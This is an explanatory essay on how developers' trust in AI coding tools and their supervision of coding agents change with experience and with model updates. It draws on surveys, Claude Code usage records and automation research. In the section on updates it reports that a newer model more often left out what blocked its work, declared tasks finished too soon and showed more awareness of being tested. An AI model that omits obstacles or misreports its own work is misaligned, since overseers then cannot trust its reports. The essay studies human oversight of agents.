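Engineers brought up trust in their written answers, though the questionnaires had no rating scale for it. Vella and Blincoe found that deciding how far to trust the tools remained part of the work at both points. In April, one engineer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, with much more fact-checking. Another was now spending more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. Vella and Blincoe looked for themes and didn't report how many engineers had become more or less cautious,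 so we can't tell which change was more common.

Some answers suggest what engineers had learned. In October, one wrote that they did not trust AI with strategic or critical code. In April, the same engineer stressed the need to notice when the model "has lost the thread of the problem" and to stop it. Someone who can recognise trouble while the tool is working need not rely only on a rule about which tasks to withhold. Another engineer felt critical of everything the tool told them about unfamiliar subjects, but was "usually pleasantly surprised". Someone who is usually pleasantly surprised either expects too little or is accepting answers that only sound right. This engineer partly acknowledged the second possibility by describing the responses as at least reasonable-sounding.

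Over the six months, 82 percent of the engineers changed the combination of tools they used, and the average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. An engineer who had used AI assistants for six months may therefore have had only a few weeks to get to know a particular one.

Some of a tool's tendencies also take months to show, even if a developer uses it all day. The share of engineers who ranked maintainability (how easily people can change the code later) as their top concern about AI tools rose from 3 to 19 percent. It was the only concern whose ranking changed significantly. Developers can run code to see whether it works, but they learn how easy it is to change only when somebody has to change it. The engineers may have been discovering problems in code that AI had written months before, though other explanations are possible, such as that they were letting AI write more code.

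Engineers reported a shift towards checking, although getting better at predicting their tools might have let them check less. They rated whether AI made them spend less or more time on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). Vella and Blincoe averaged the ratings for reviewing, testing and debugging, then subtracted the average for designing, writing and restructuring code. The difference rose significantly, from 0.26 to 0.53. Individuals varied a great deal, and for code review, 40 percent moved towards more time and 23 percent towards less. The shift does not necessarily mean that engineers trusted the tools less. If an assistant writes more of the code, there is more to check, even for someone who checks each piece more lightly.

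Opinions about productivity were much steadier. In both months, 84 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 77 percent of the engineers who answered twice gave the same rating both times. Over the same period, the share who said AI made some part of their working experience worse (their mental effort, their concentration or the speed of feedback) rose from 14 to 27 percent. A researcher who asked only about productivity might have concluded that these engineers had settled into using AI before the study began.

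The engineers who stayed in the study may also have been more favourable to AI than those who left. About 40 percent of the October respondents are missing from the matched group. The missing respondents resembled those who stayed in gender, experience, role, programming language, country and company size, but the comparison didn't include attitudes to AI.

### Comparing one year with the next

The annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, seems to show much larger changes in trust. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 43 percent of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and about 30 percent distrusted it. A year later, more respondents distrusted it than trusted it. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46 percent distrusted it. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026)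 quotes 33 percent as the share who trusted it, while Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29 percent.

According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87 percent of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, compared with 31 percent the year before, but Stack Overflow had changed the question. In 2024 it asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" and offered five answers, from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", with a neutral one in the middle. The 2025 results also describe trust in accuracy, and refer to people "highly or somewhat" trusting the tools. In 2026 Stack Overflow asked about trust in the output of AI tools or agents, without mentioning accuracy, and the 14,304 respondents each chose one of six statements.

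| Answer in 2026 (shortened) | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% | 39.2% |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% | 87.2% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% | |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% | |

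Stack Overflow gets its 87 percent by adding the first four answers. Someone who reads every line an agent writes because they expect mistakes could reasonably have chosen "somewhat distrust" under the old wording and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" under the new one. They would have moved from the distrustful group to the trusting one without changing their attitude. Depending on which answers count as trust, the figure for 2026 could be 7, 23, 39 or 87 percent.

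The 31 percent also doesn't match either figure for trust in 2025, 33 or 29 percent. It does match the 2025 press release's figure for distrust of AI output in 2024, so someone may have copied the wrong number. Stack Overflow also writes that 48 percent trust AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks, although low-risk tasks were a separate answer.

Stack Overflow asked a more consistent question about whether people were favourable towards using AI tools in their work. The favourable share was 72 percent in 2024, 60 percent in 2025 and 62 percent in 2026, while the unfavourable share was 6, 20 and 22 percent. This is only indirect evidence, because a person can like a tool without trusting it. Still, if trust had almost tripled in a year, favourable views would probably have risen by more than two points.

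The fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 is more believable, since Stack Overflow reported trust in accuracy in both years. It still doesn't show that individual developers lost trust as they gained experience, because different people take part each year, as Vella and Blincoe point out. Our World in Data notes that respondents also choose to take part, so they are not a random sample of developers. The mix of countries could also affect the results, since trust ranged from 56 percent in India to 22 percent in Germany among the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025.

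Reluctant new users, perhaps told by their employers to use AI, could explain a good part of the fall in trust. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 79 percent in 2025. In a group of 100 developers, 62 would have used AI in 2024, and about 27 of those (43 percent) would have trusted it. If 17 more started using AI in 2025 and none of them trusted it, the share of users who trusted it would fall to 34 percent without anyone changing their mind. At least some newcomers probably did trust AI, so some experienced users probably lost trust.

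Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71 percent of daily users view AI tools favourably, compared with 62 percent of respondents overall. People may come to like the tools by using them, or those who like them may use them more. To separate these explanations, Stack Overflow would have to survey the same people every year with the same questions.

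### Trusting what you can check

The survey's most popular answer in 2026, "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", could describe two different habits. Some developers may check every result and keep whatever passes, relying on tests or their own reading, so they hardly need to trust the tool. Others may let the tool work with little supervision on tasks where a mistake would be obvious and easy to fix. The survey doesn't separate these groups, so researchers would need records of what developers do to measure each one.

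The ways developers use AI fit this answer. Stack Overflow found in 2026 that 67 percent of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61 percent for debugging, but only 20 percent to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Developers can quickly recognise a mistake in familiar code, whereas a mistake on a live system may affect customers before anyone notices it. Stack Overflow also found that 93 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. The company has a commercial interest in that finding because it licenses its collection of answers to AI companies.

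Engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study described similar conditions. One almost never let AI write production code, and never kept code that they didn't understand or wouldn't have written themselves. Another wouldn't risk their reputation on an AI's answer without confirming it elsewhere. Checking can be harder for colleagues, who see the finished code but haven't watched the tool produce it. One engineer said they trusted developers who used AI heavily "much less" to know exactly what the code was doing.

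A developer can apply this kind of condition from their first day with a tool. The developer at the online shop can check a fix for the double delivery charge in a minute or two, by placing a test order and changing the address. If they ask the agent to reorganise how the shop stores old orders, a mistake might stay hidden until a customer asks for a refund months later. Knowing the shop is enough to tell them which job is easier to check, even if they have never used the agent. This may be one reason students with ten days' experience and engineers who had used AI for at least six months both put so much weight on checking.

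Trusting only what is easy to check may also slow down learning. As with tools A and B, knowing where a tool fails is most useful on tasks that are slow to check. But developers who keep those tasks for themselves never see how the tool handles them. A developer could use AI every day for years on the same kinds of work without finding out whether it could do more.

Developers can also be wrong about what they have verified. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and others in which people who used an AI assistant wrote significantly more insecure code than people without one, yet felt more confident that their code was secure. Insecure code often gives the right result in ordinary use, so a developer who sees it work may reasonably feel that they have checked it. More months of the same checking wouldn't reveal the flaw, and each apparent success could make them trust the tool a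 little more.

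## How does supervision of coding agents change over hundreds of sessions?

Researchers can use usage records to track developers over hundreds of sessions without asking them any questions. The records measure how much developers rely on the agent but don't include their predictions, so they can't show directly whether developers knew what the agent would do.

The fullest published account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, unless they changed its settings. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions.

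Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

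The people at the far end of these curves used Claude Code heavily. Anthropic included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Someone who starts one session a day would need two years to reach that number, and might behave differently by then.

### Who stops the agent, and why

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason the work stopped. These were the most common reasons:

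| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
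| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

About a third of interruptions supplied context or corrected Claude. These interruptions are the most likely to come from a user who saw trouble ahead, though some may make up for a poor first request. Another 19 percent had little to do with mistakes, because the user had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their mind. Anthropic would have to break these reasons down by experience to show that long-term users interrupt more because they are better at spotting trouble.

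Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some ability to recognize its own uncertainty, but adds that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Users who rely on Claude to ask therefore still need to know the situations in which it is likely to continue without asking.

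### The longest turns

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic argues that better models alone can't explain this increase, because it was smooth and didn't jump with each new release. It suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent, that people were setting it more ambitious tasks and that the product was improving.

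The smooth rise is weaker evidence of growing trust than it looks. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. Lee and See also describe an equation for operators' trust in which trust rises gradually after a sudden improvement in a machine's performance. Because so few turns are this long, a small number of enthusiasts could account for much of the rise.

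After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks the new users may have changed the mix of sessions. It also suggests that people moved from hobby projects over the holidays to more tightly defined tasks at work. If changes in users and tasks can shorten the longest turns, they may also have contributed to the earlier increase.

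Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because one measure counts interventions per session and the other counts interruptions per turn. But many of the staff were presumably gaining experience too, so experience doesn't always lead people to step in more, since even attentive users have fewer reasons to stop an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

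### Three explanations for the same curves

Auto-approval and interruptions could both rise with experience for at least three reasons. Users may have learned when they need to step in, or they may have adjusted the settings to suit themselves. Or users may not have changed much, and the ones who supervise this way are those who kept using the agent.

If users have learned when to step in, they should interrupt mostly when the agent is going wrong. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 turns out of 100. One user interrupts nine turns, including seven of those 10. Another interrupts nine turns at random and catches, on average, about one of the 10. Both interrupt 9 percent of turns. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to compare how often the agent went wrong in interrupted and uninterrupted turns. It could test prediction more directly by asking some users, before a turn, how likely they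 were to have to step in.

Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input even if the users had learned nothing. Comparing interruptions on tasks of similar difficulty would help rule out this explanation.

The rise in auto-approve may have more to do with convenience than with trust. Anthropic describes the rise as gradual, "suggesting a steady accumulation of trust", but an average can rise gradually even when each user switches suddenly. If 20 users out of 100 switched permanently to auto-approve at different points in their first 750 sessions, the average would climb smoothly from 20 to 40 percent. Some of them might have switched on the day they discovered the setting or got tired of the prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may be users configuring the product to match their preferences.

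Long tasks also make it impractical to approve every step. Among agents that customers had built with its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex ones. People apparently supervise complex tasks less closely, even though agents have more opportunities to go wrong on them. Anthropic thinks this is partly because complex tasks have more steps, and that experienced users may also set more of these tasks.

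Records of individual users could show whether people auto-approve because they have learned what an agent will do or because it is convenient. A developer who has learned which tasks the agent gets wrong would probably turn auto-approve on for some kinds of work and off for others, while one who simply dislikes prompts would leave it on for everything. The published figure doesn't show which habit users have because it is a share of sessions, so 40 percent could mean that 40 percent of users always auto-approve or that every user does so in 40 percent of their sessions.

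The same records would show how much of the change comes from people leaving. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 18 of the auto-approvers and 27 of the others are still using the agent at session 750, the share who auto-approve rises to 40 percent without anyone changing a setting. Interruptions could rise this way too, if watchful users get better results and stay while those who miss the agent's mistakes get frustrated and leave. Anthropic could check by looking at the first 50 sessions of everyone who reached 750. If they already used auto-approve in 40 percent of those early sessions, experience didn't cause the difference between new and long-term users.

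The agent also changed during the five months. New users joined throughout, but most of those who reached 750 sessions must have done so towards the end, when they had newer versions of Claude Code. A fair comparison would match new and experienced users who used the same model in the same week. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans no longer require approval of each action from 14 August 2026, and an automated check blocks risky actions instead. Later records will therefore be harder to interpret, because a session without manual approval no longer shows that the user chose to work that way.

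Anthropic was also studying its own product. It concludes that models can handle more independence than users give them, which serves its commercial interest in selling agents. Claude did much of the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions themselves. Anthropic states these limits, and few others could have done the study because outsiders don't have the records. Other companies have similar records for their own products. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 to study the computing load that agents create. Such records could also show whether Copilot users change their supervision in the same way.

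### Learning or inattention?

A user who checks less may have learned where checks are unnecessary or may have stopped paying attention. Automation researchers call the second case complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions generally require that a person monitors an automated system less often than they should and that failures result. Checking less is therefore not enough to make someone complacent.

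In the worked example, Tool B makes 20 errors in 100 tasks, all within a recognisable group of 25. A developer who checks only that group loses 550 minutes. One who checks 25 tasks at random will find about five of the errors, miss about 15, and lose 2,050 minutes in total, twice the time needed to check everything. Both developers have cut their checking by three-quarters, so a record of how much they checked would not distinguish them.

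Research on older kinds of automation gives some reason to worry that long experience doesn't prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Training and instructions also didn't prevent automation bias, in which people follow an imperfect aid's wrong advice or miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

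Developers who run several agents at once, or do other work while an agent is busy, work in conditions where complacency arises. More reliable agents could increase complacency, since *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research suggesting that it is more likely with highly reliable systems. But the review predates coding agents by many years, and developers can run tests or undo a change, which people watching a live system often can't do.

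Inattention may also stop people learning. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes an experiment in which people classified ships with an automated aid and had nothing else to do. Its discussion suggests that busier people might stop tracking how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier judgements, "essentially pausing learning". The experiment didn't test this, but the same could happen in coding. A developer who forms an opinion of an agent in the first 50 sessions and then stops tracking its performance could still hold that opinion at session 750, even if it was wrong.

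There is some direct evidence of inattention. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve almost all permission prompts, and that most people in an experiment let a clearly dangerous command through, especially late in a session. People who approve without reading give the agent as much freedom as auto-approve does, so switching to auto-approve may sometimes reduce supervision less than it appears to.

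Heavier reliance can also go with good performance. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, professional airport screeners followed an automated aid more than novices did. Their detection rates were high with or without it, and novices didn't match them even with the aid. How much the screeners relied on the aid was unrelated to how much they said they trusted it. Their expertise was in reading X-ray images, which may have made relying on the aid safer.

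### When trust doesn't predict behaviour

When Anthropic describes trust as accumulating, it assumes that people supervise less because they trust more. Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026) tested a similar link in *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers*, with 27 students on introductory programming courses at two American universities. The students had two 20-minute periods to solve up to eight small Python problems with GitHub Copilot. They could move to the next problem only when their code passed a set of tests, and the top two scorers at each university won a bonus. Before and after each period, they filled in a trust questionnaire adapted from the one Muir and Moray used in the pasteurisation plant.

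Students who trusted Copilot more at the start of a period didn't accept more of its code. Each extra point of trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 1 percent fewer acceptances, with a margin of error from about 10 percent fewer to 8 percent more. But students accepted 22 percent more in the second period than in the first, so their behaviour changed with experience.

Students who accepted more code from Copilot completed more problems, about 2 percent more for each acceptance. This may partly be because students who finished a problem got another one on which to use Copilot. Completing problems raised trust only slightly. Students had to finish about three problems for their trust to stay level, but the median student finished two. The trust of a student who finished all eight would have risen by about 0.9 points.

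Gardella and colleagues think trust may have mattered little because accepting a suggestion carried almost no risk. Students could run the tests at once and delete anything that failed. They also note that they counted only code accepted through Copilot's built-in controls, not code that students retyped or copied by hand. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a modest link between trust and acceptance. Still, the result is a reason not to treat auto-approve as a measure of trust, particularly where the user can easily undo what the agent does. The questionnaire also asked how predictable students expected Copilot to be, but the researchers combined those answers with the ones on competence, dependability and faith, so the study can't show whether students felt they were learning to predict it.

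### Faults that teach nothing

The students knew within seconds whether Copilot's code worked, but developers may never get such feedback about security flaws. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The engineers chose from three tasks, none of which mentioned security: adding a feature that lets users update their profiles, setting up a new project, or fixing a bug that mixed up files when several people uploaded them at once.

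All 14 engineers left security out of their first request, according to the paper's main account (one passage gives 12 of 14), even though they had just been discussing it. Only two found security flaws that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the new profile feature took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it identified the risk of attacks that overwhelm a server with traffic.

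An engineer who missed the profile flaw would have seen a working feature. If they used the agent for 300 similar features and never noticed a flaw, they might conclude that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, even if every feature was insecure. Bappy and colleagues also found that engineers placed similar trust in routine code and security-critical code. Most had said they didn't fully trust AI with security, but this caution had little effect on what they did in the coding session.

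Career experience didn't predict who would find the flaws. The researchers grouped engineers by whether they had started work before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, or later, and the two who found the flaws came from different groups. This is a weak test of whether people learn from long use of a tool, because the groups were based on when people started work and nobody had more than five years' experience. Some participants may also have taken less care than usual because the code was only for a study. One was satisfied with the result but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be".

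In the same study, one engineer did learn from experience. After an agent repeatedly made changes he didn't intend, he supervised it more closely by taking away its permission to write files. He could learn from those changes because he saw them in his own code. If this is typical, developers could become good at predicting which files an agent will touch while learning very little about whether its code is secure. Checking less would then be reasonable for the agent's visible habits but dangerous for its hidden faults. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of fault in the work of new and experienced users and comparing which ones each group catches.

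### Knowing the tool and knowing the task

Over 750 sessions, a developer also gets to know their own project better. That could explain part of the rise in interruptions, because supplying missing technical context takes knowledge of the task and may require very little knowledge of the agent.

The two kinds of knowledge are easy to tell apart at the online shop. A payments specialist who installed the agent this morning knows exactly what a correct fix must do, including what happens to the delivery charge after a partial refund, and so is better able to recognise a wrong one. A developer who has used the agent for six months but never worked on payments is better able to predict what it will change, such as adding a test and tidying some neighbouring code.

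Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures users' knowledge of the task across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. It considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they specified exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to enforce.

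Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was solid evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. It compared sessions that matched in type of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated people in software jobs from everyone else.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
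| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject helped nearly as much as mastery. A typical request from an expert also led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experienced supervisors may therefore let an agent run for longer because they give it better instructions, even if they have become no better at predicting it.

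Some of the gap in verified success may come from how Anthropic measured it. Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same session. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and the tests also produce the evidence that a verified success requires. A session that goes badly might also make its user look less competent. Partial success depends less on such evidence, and novices still did worse on it, so the measurement method probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

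Anthropic's expertise ratings may also partly reflect familiarity with the tool. Someone who has used Claude Code for months may be rated more expert because they know what it tends to misunderstand and give more precise directions. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it provides little evidence of how individuals change. Anthropic's February study counted sessions without rating expertise, and its June study rated expertise without counting earlier sessions. By combining the two measures, Anthropic could compare task experts who are new to the agent with long-term users who are new to the task, and see which group steps in at the right moments.

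### Does the benefit grow with use?

If developers learn where a tool works best, they should get more out of it the longer they use it. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) was early to report this pattern. It found in GitHub Copilot usage records that users accepted about 30 percent of suggestions, and it concluded that the productivity benefit grew over time. But it counted accepted suggestions as productivity gains, and people may also accept more code because they read it less carefully.

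*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), a later study, examined 16,223 software engineers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, over 43 weeks from February to December 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks with Copilot to the same person's weeks without it, and did not follow how engineers learned over that period. It counted completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and adjusted for time spent coding and browsing the web. Engineers completed 21 percent more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39 percent more with moderate use and 40.5 percent more with heavy use.

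These figures describe how much people used Copilot in a given week, not how long they had been using it. Leaving out the adjustments for coding and browsing time, the model is

ln E[P] = a + w + βU

where E[P] is the expected number of pull requests an engineer starts that week and later completes, a is that engineer's usual level, w is whatever affected everyone in that week, and βU is the effect of their level of Copilot use. For heavy use βU is 0.340, and e^0.340 is 1.405, which gives the 40.5 percent. To test whether the benefit grows with experience, the researchers would need another term, such as γUM, where M is the number of months the engineer has used Copilot. A positive γ would mean that the same amount of use brought a bigger gain later on. Without that term, β is an average over the whole period.

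In one study of engineers using Copilot, the closest test of learning was whether use in one week predicted output in the next. The previous week's use added almost nothing to the prediction once the current week's use was accounted for. So a week of heavy use doesn't seem to make the following week more productive. But a week is too short to reveal slow learning, and many of the engineers may have been using Copilot long before the study began.

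Heilman and colleagues can't rule out that engineers used Copilot more in weeks when their work happened to be easier. If engineers chose to use it more when the work suited it, that would be a sign that they had learned what it was good at. Pull request counts can't show whether engineers made that choice. The researchers would need forecasts of what Copilot will do from engineers with different lengths of experience.

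## What happens to what users have learned when the model changes?

A developer learns to predict one version of a coding tool, and then the provider replaces it. The new version usually makes fewer errors, but it can still leave the developer worse off if some of those errors occur in tasks they had learned not to check.

### Fewer errors, in new places

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score. It is the share of the cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

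C = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right)

The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors, and 0 if the new model fails on everything the old one could do. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper by the same researchers, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust its advice about elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy from 95 to 98 percent but introduces errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make wrong decisions about some of them.

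The same thing can happen with code. Suppose a model gets 80 of a developer's 100 tasks right, and the developer has learned which 20 it gets wrong and checks only those. As before, a check takes 6 minutes, fixing an error found that way takes 20, and an unnoticed error adds 120 minutes of work. A new model then gets 90 tasks right. Four of its 10 errors are among the 20 tasks the developer checks, and the other six are among the 80 they don't. The new model gets 74 of the 80 tasks right that the old model did, so compatibility is 92.5 percent.

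| What the developer checks | Cost with the old model | Cost with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 tasks the old model gets wrong | 520 minutes | 920 minutes |
| Everything | 1,000 minutes | 800 minutes |
| Exactly the tasks the current model gets wrong | 520 minutes | 260 minutes |

If the developer keeps their old habits, they spend 120 minutes on checks, 80 on fixing four errors and 720 on the consequences of the six they missed. The update halves the number of errors but raises the developer's total time by 77 percent. The same update saves 200 minutes for a newcomer who checks everything.

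Relying on old habits takes the developer 660 minutes longer than perfect knowledge of the new model would. Only 96 of those minutes go to needless checks of tasks the new model now gets right. The other 564 come from the six missed errors. The developer therefore needs to learn where the new model is worse much more urgently than where it is better.

If k of the new model's 10 errors fall on tasks the developer doesn't check, the total is 320 + 100k minutes. With two such errors, the developer takes as long as with the old model. With five or more, they would do better to check everything. In this example, a developer who doesn't change their habits loses time from the update if the compatibility score is below 97.5 percent, so even a score of 92.5 percent is too low.

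New errors do less harm to a user who would have checked those tasks anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with a particular user. An update is "locally compatible" if the new model is still right on every task where the user trusted the old model and it was right. If all six new errors were in payments code, a colleague who always checks payments code would catch every one.

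### Marvin gets an update

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues returned to the assembly-line game in which workers learn when to accept advice from an AI called Marvin. The game now lasted 150 rounds. After 75 of them, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent, and what happened to its errors depended on the worker's group:

- **Same boundary:** Marvin's errors stayed in the same region, such as blue squares.
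- **Compatible:** the region shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors.
- **Incompatible:** Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously got right.

Workers who received the incompatible update did worse than workers whose Marvin never improved. The compatible update raised performance. The researchers attribute the incompatible group's results to having to learn a new error boundary. That group's performance fell after the update and later settled again.

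The game penalized mistakes heavily, and with smaller penalties the extra accuracy might have outweighed the new errors. But the game gave immediate feedback, which made relearning easier than it would be in coding.

Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary training doesn't preserve compatibility. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a patient would die in hospital and whether a borrower would repay a loan. The larger training set improved performance every time, but the better classifier got right only 40 to 76 percent of the cases the weaker one had got right. These classifiers are far simpler than coding models, and 200 examples is very few, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how compatible two versions of a coding agent are likely to be.

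A developer of AI systems can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors. Training normally minimises a loss L, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues minimise

L + λD

where D equals the usual loss on examples the old model got right and zero on the rest. The larger λ is, the more a new error counts compared with an old one. They found that some compatibility came at little cost in accuracy, but that pushing for more eventually made the new model noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the penalty to each user, with benefits that varied widely between users.

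Compatibility is harder to measure in coding models because their output varies from run to run. The erratic tool described earlier, which has a 90 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task, would score only 90 percent for compatibility with itself. To find the effect of an update, researchers would need to run the old model twice and measure how far the new model's score falls below that of the second run.

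### When behaviour changes but ability doesn't

An update can also spoil a user's predictions without making the model less able. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Much less of the June versions' code ran when the researchers executed the responses directly. One cause was that the June versions put marks around the code that make a chat window display it as a block. Running those marks as Python produces an error, even if the code between them is correct.

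Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, replied that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The researchers hadn't tested whether the code was correct with the marks removed. In another test, they had asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and all of them were. It mostly answered yes in March and no in June, which looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the model had been guessing both times and only its usual guess had changed.

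The critics were right that GPT-4 could program as well as before, but a change in behaviour is enough to cause problems for someone who relies on predicting the model. A script that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have broken. The fault was easy to notice, and a line or two of code could strip out the marks. Today's coding agents edit files themselves, so this problem rarely arises.

A more recent example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

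The developer at the online shop may have learned that their agent always reports what it couldn't do, and so may check closely only when the final report mentions a problem. Suppose that after an update the agent can't find the file of sample orders, skips the test and reports only that it has fixed the double delivery charge. The developer sees no problem in the report and moves on. The new model may well be the better programmer, but the developer's rule for deciding when to check no longer works. How often this happens also depends on the tool. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

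Similar test scores are also limited evidence that two models will behave similarly at work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. Early testers complained of problems that the benchmarks hadn't led them to expect. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they described unproductive loops and tasks that the model declared finished too soon. OpenAI believes some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, their first impressions were of a version that the public never used.

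### Changes under the same name

Developers know to be careful when they see a new version number, but a tool can also change while the model's name stays the same, as happened twice with Anthropic's Claude models.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three server faults that made some of Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change to how the servers shared their work. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English responses, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes excluded the most likely next token, depending on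 unrelated details, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

These faults would have made it hard for developers to learn from each other. If the wrong kind of server handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-up requests. One developer could therefore get poor results all afternoon while a colleague using the same model on the same project noticed nothing wrong. Both would be describing their experience accurately without having learned anything lasting about Sonnet 4.

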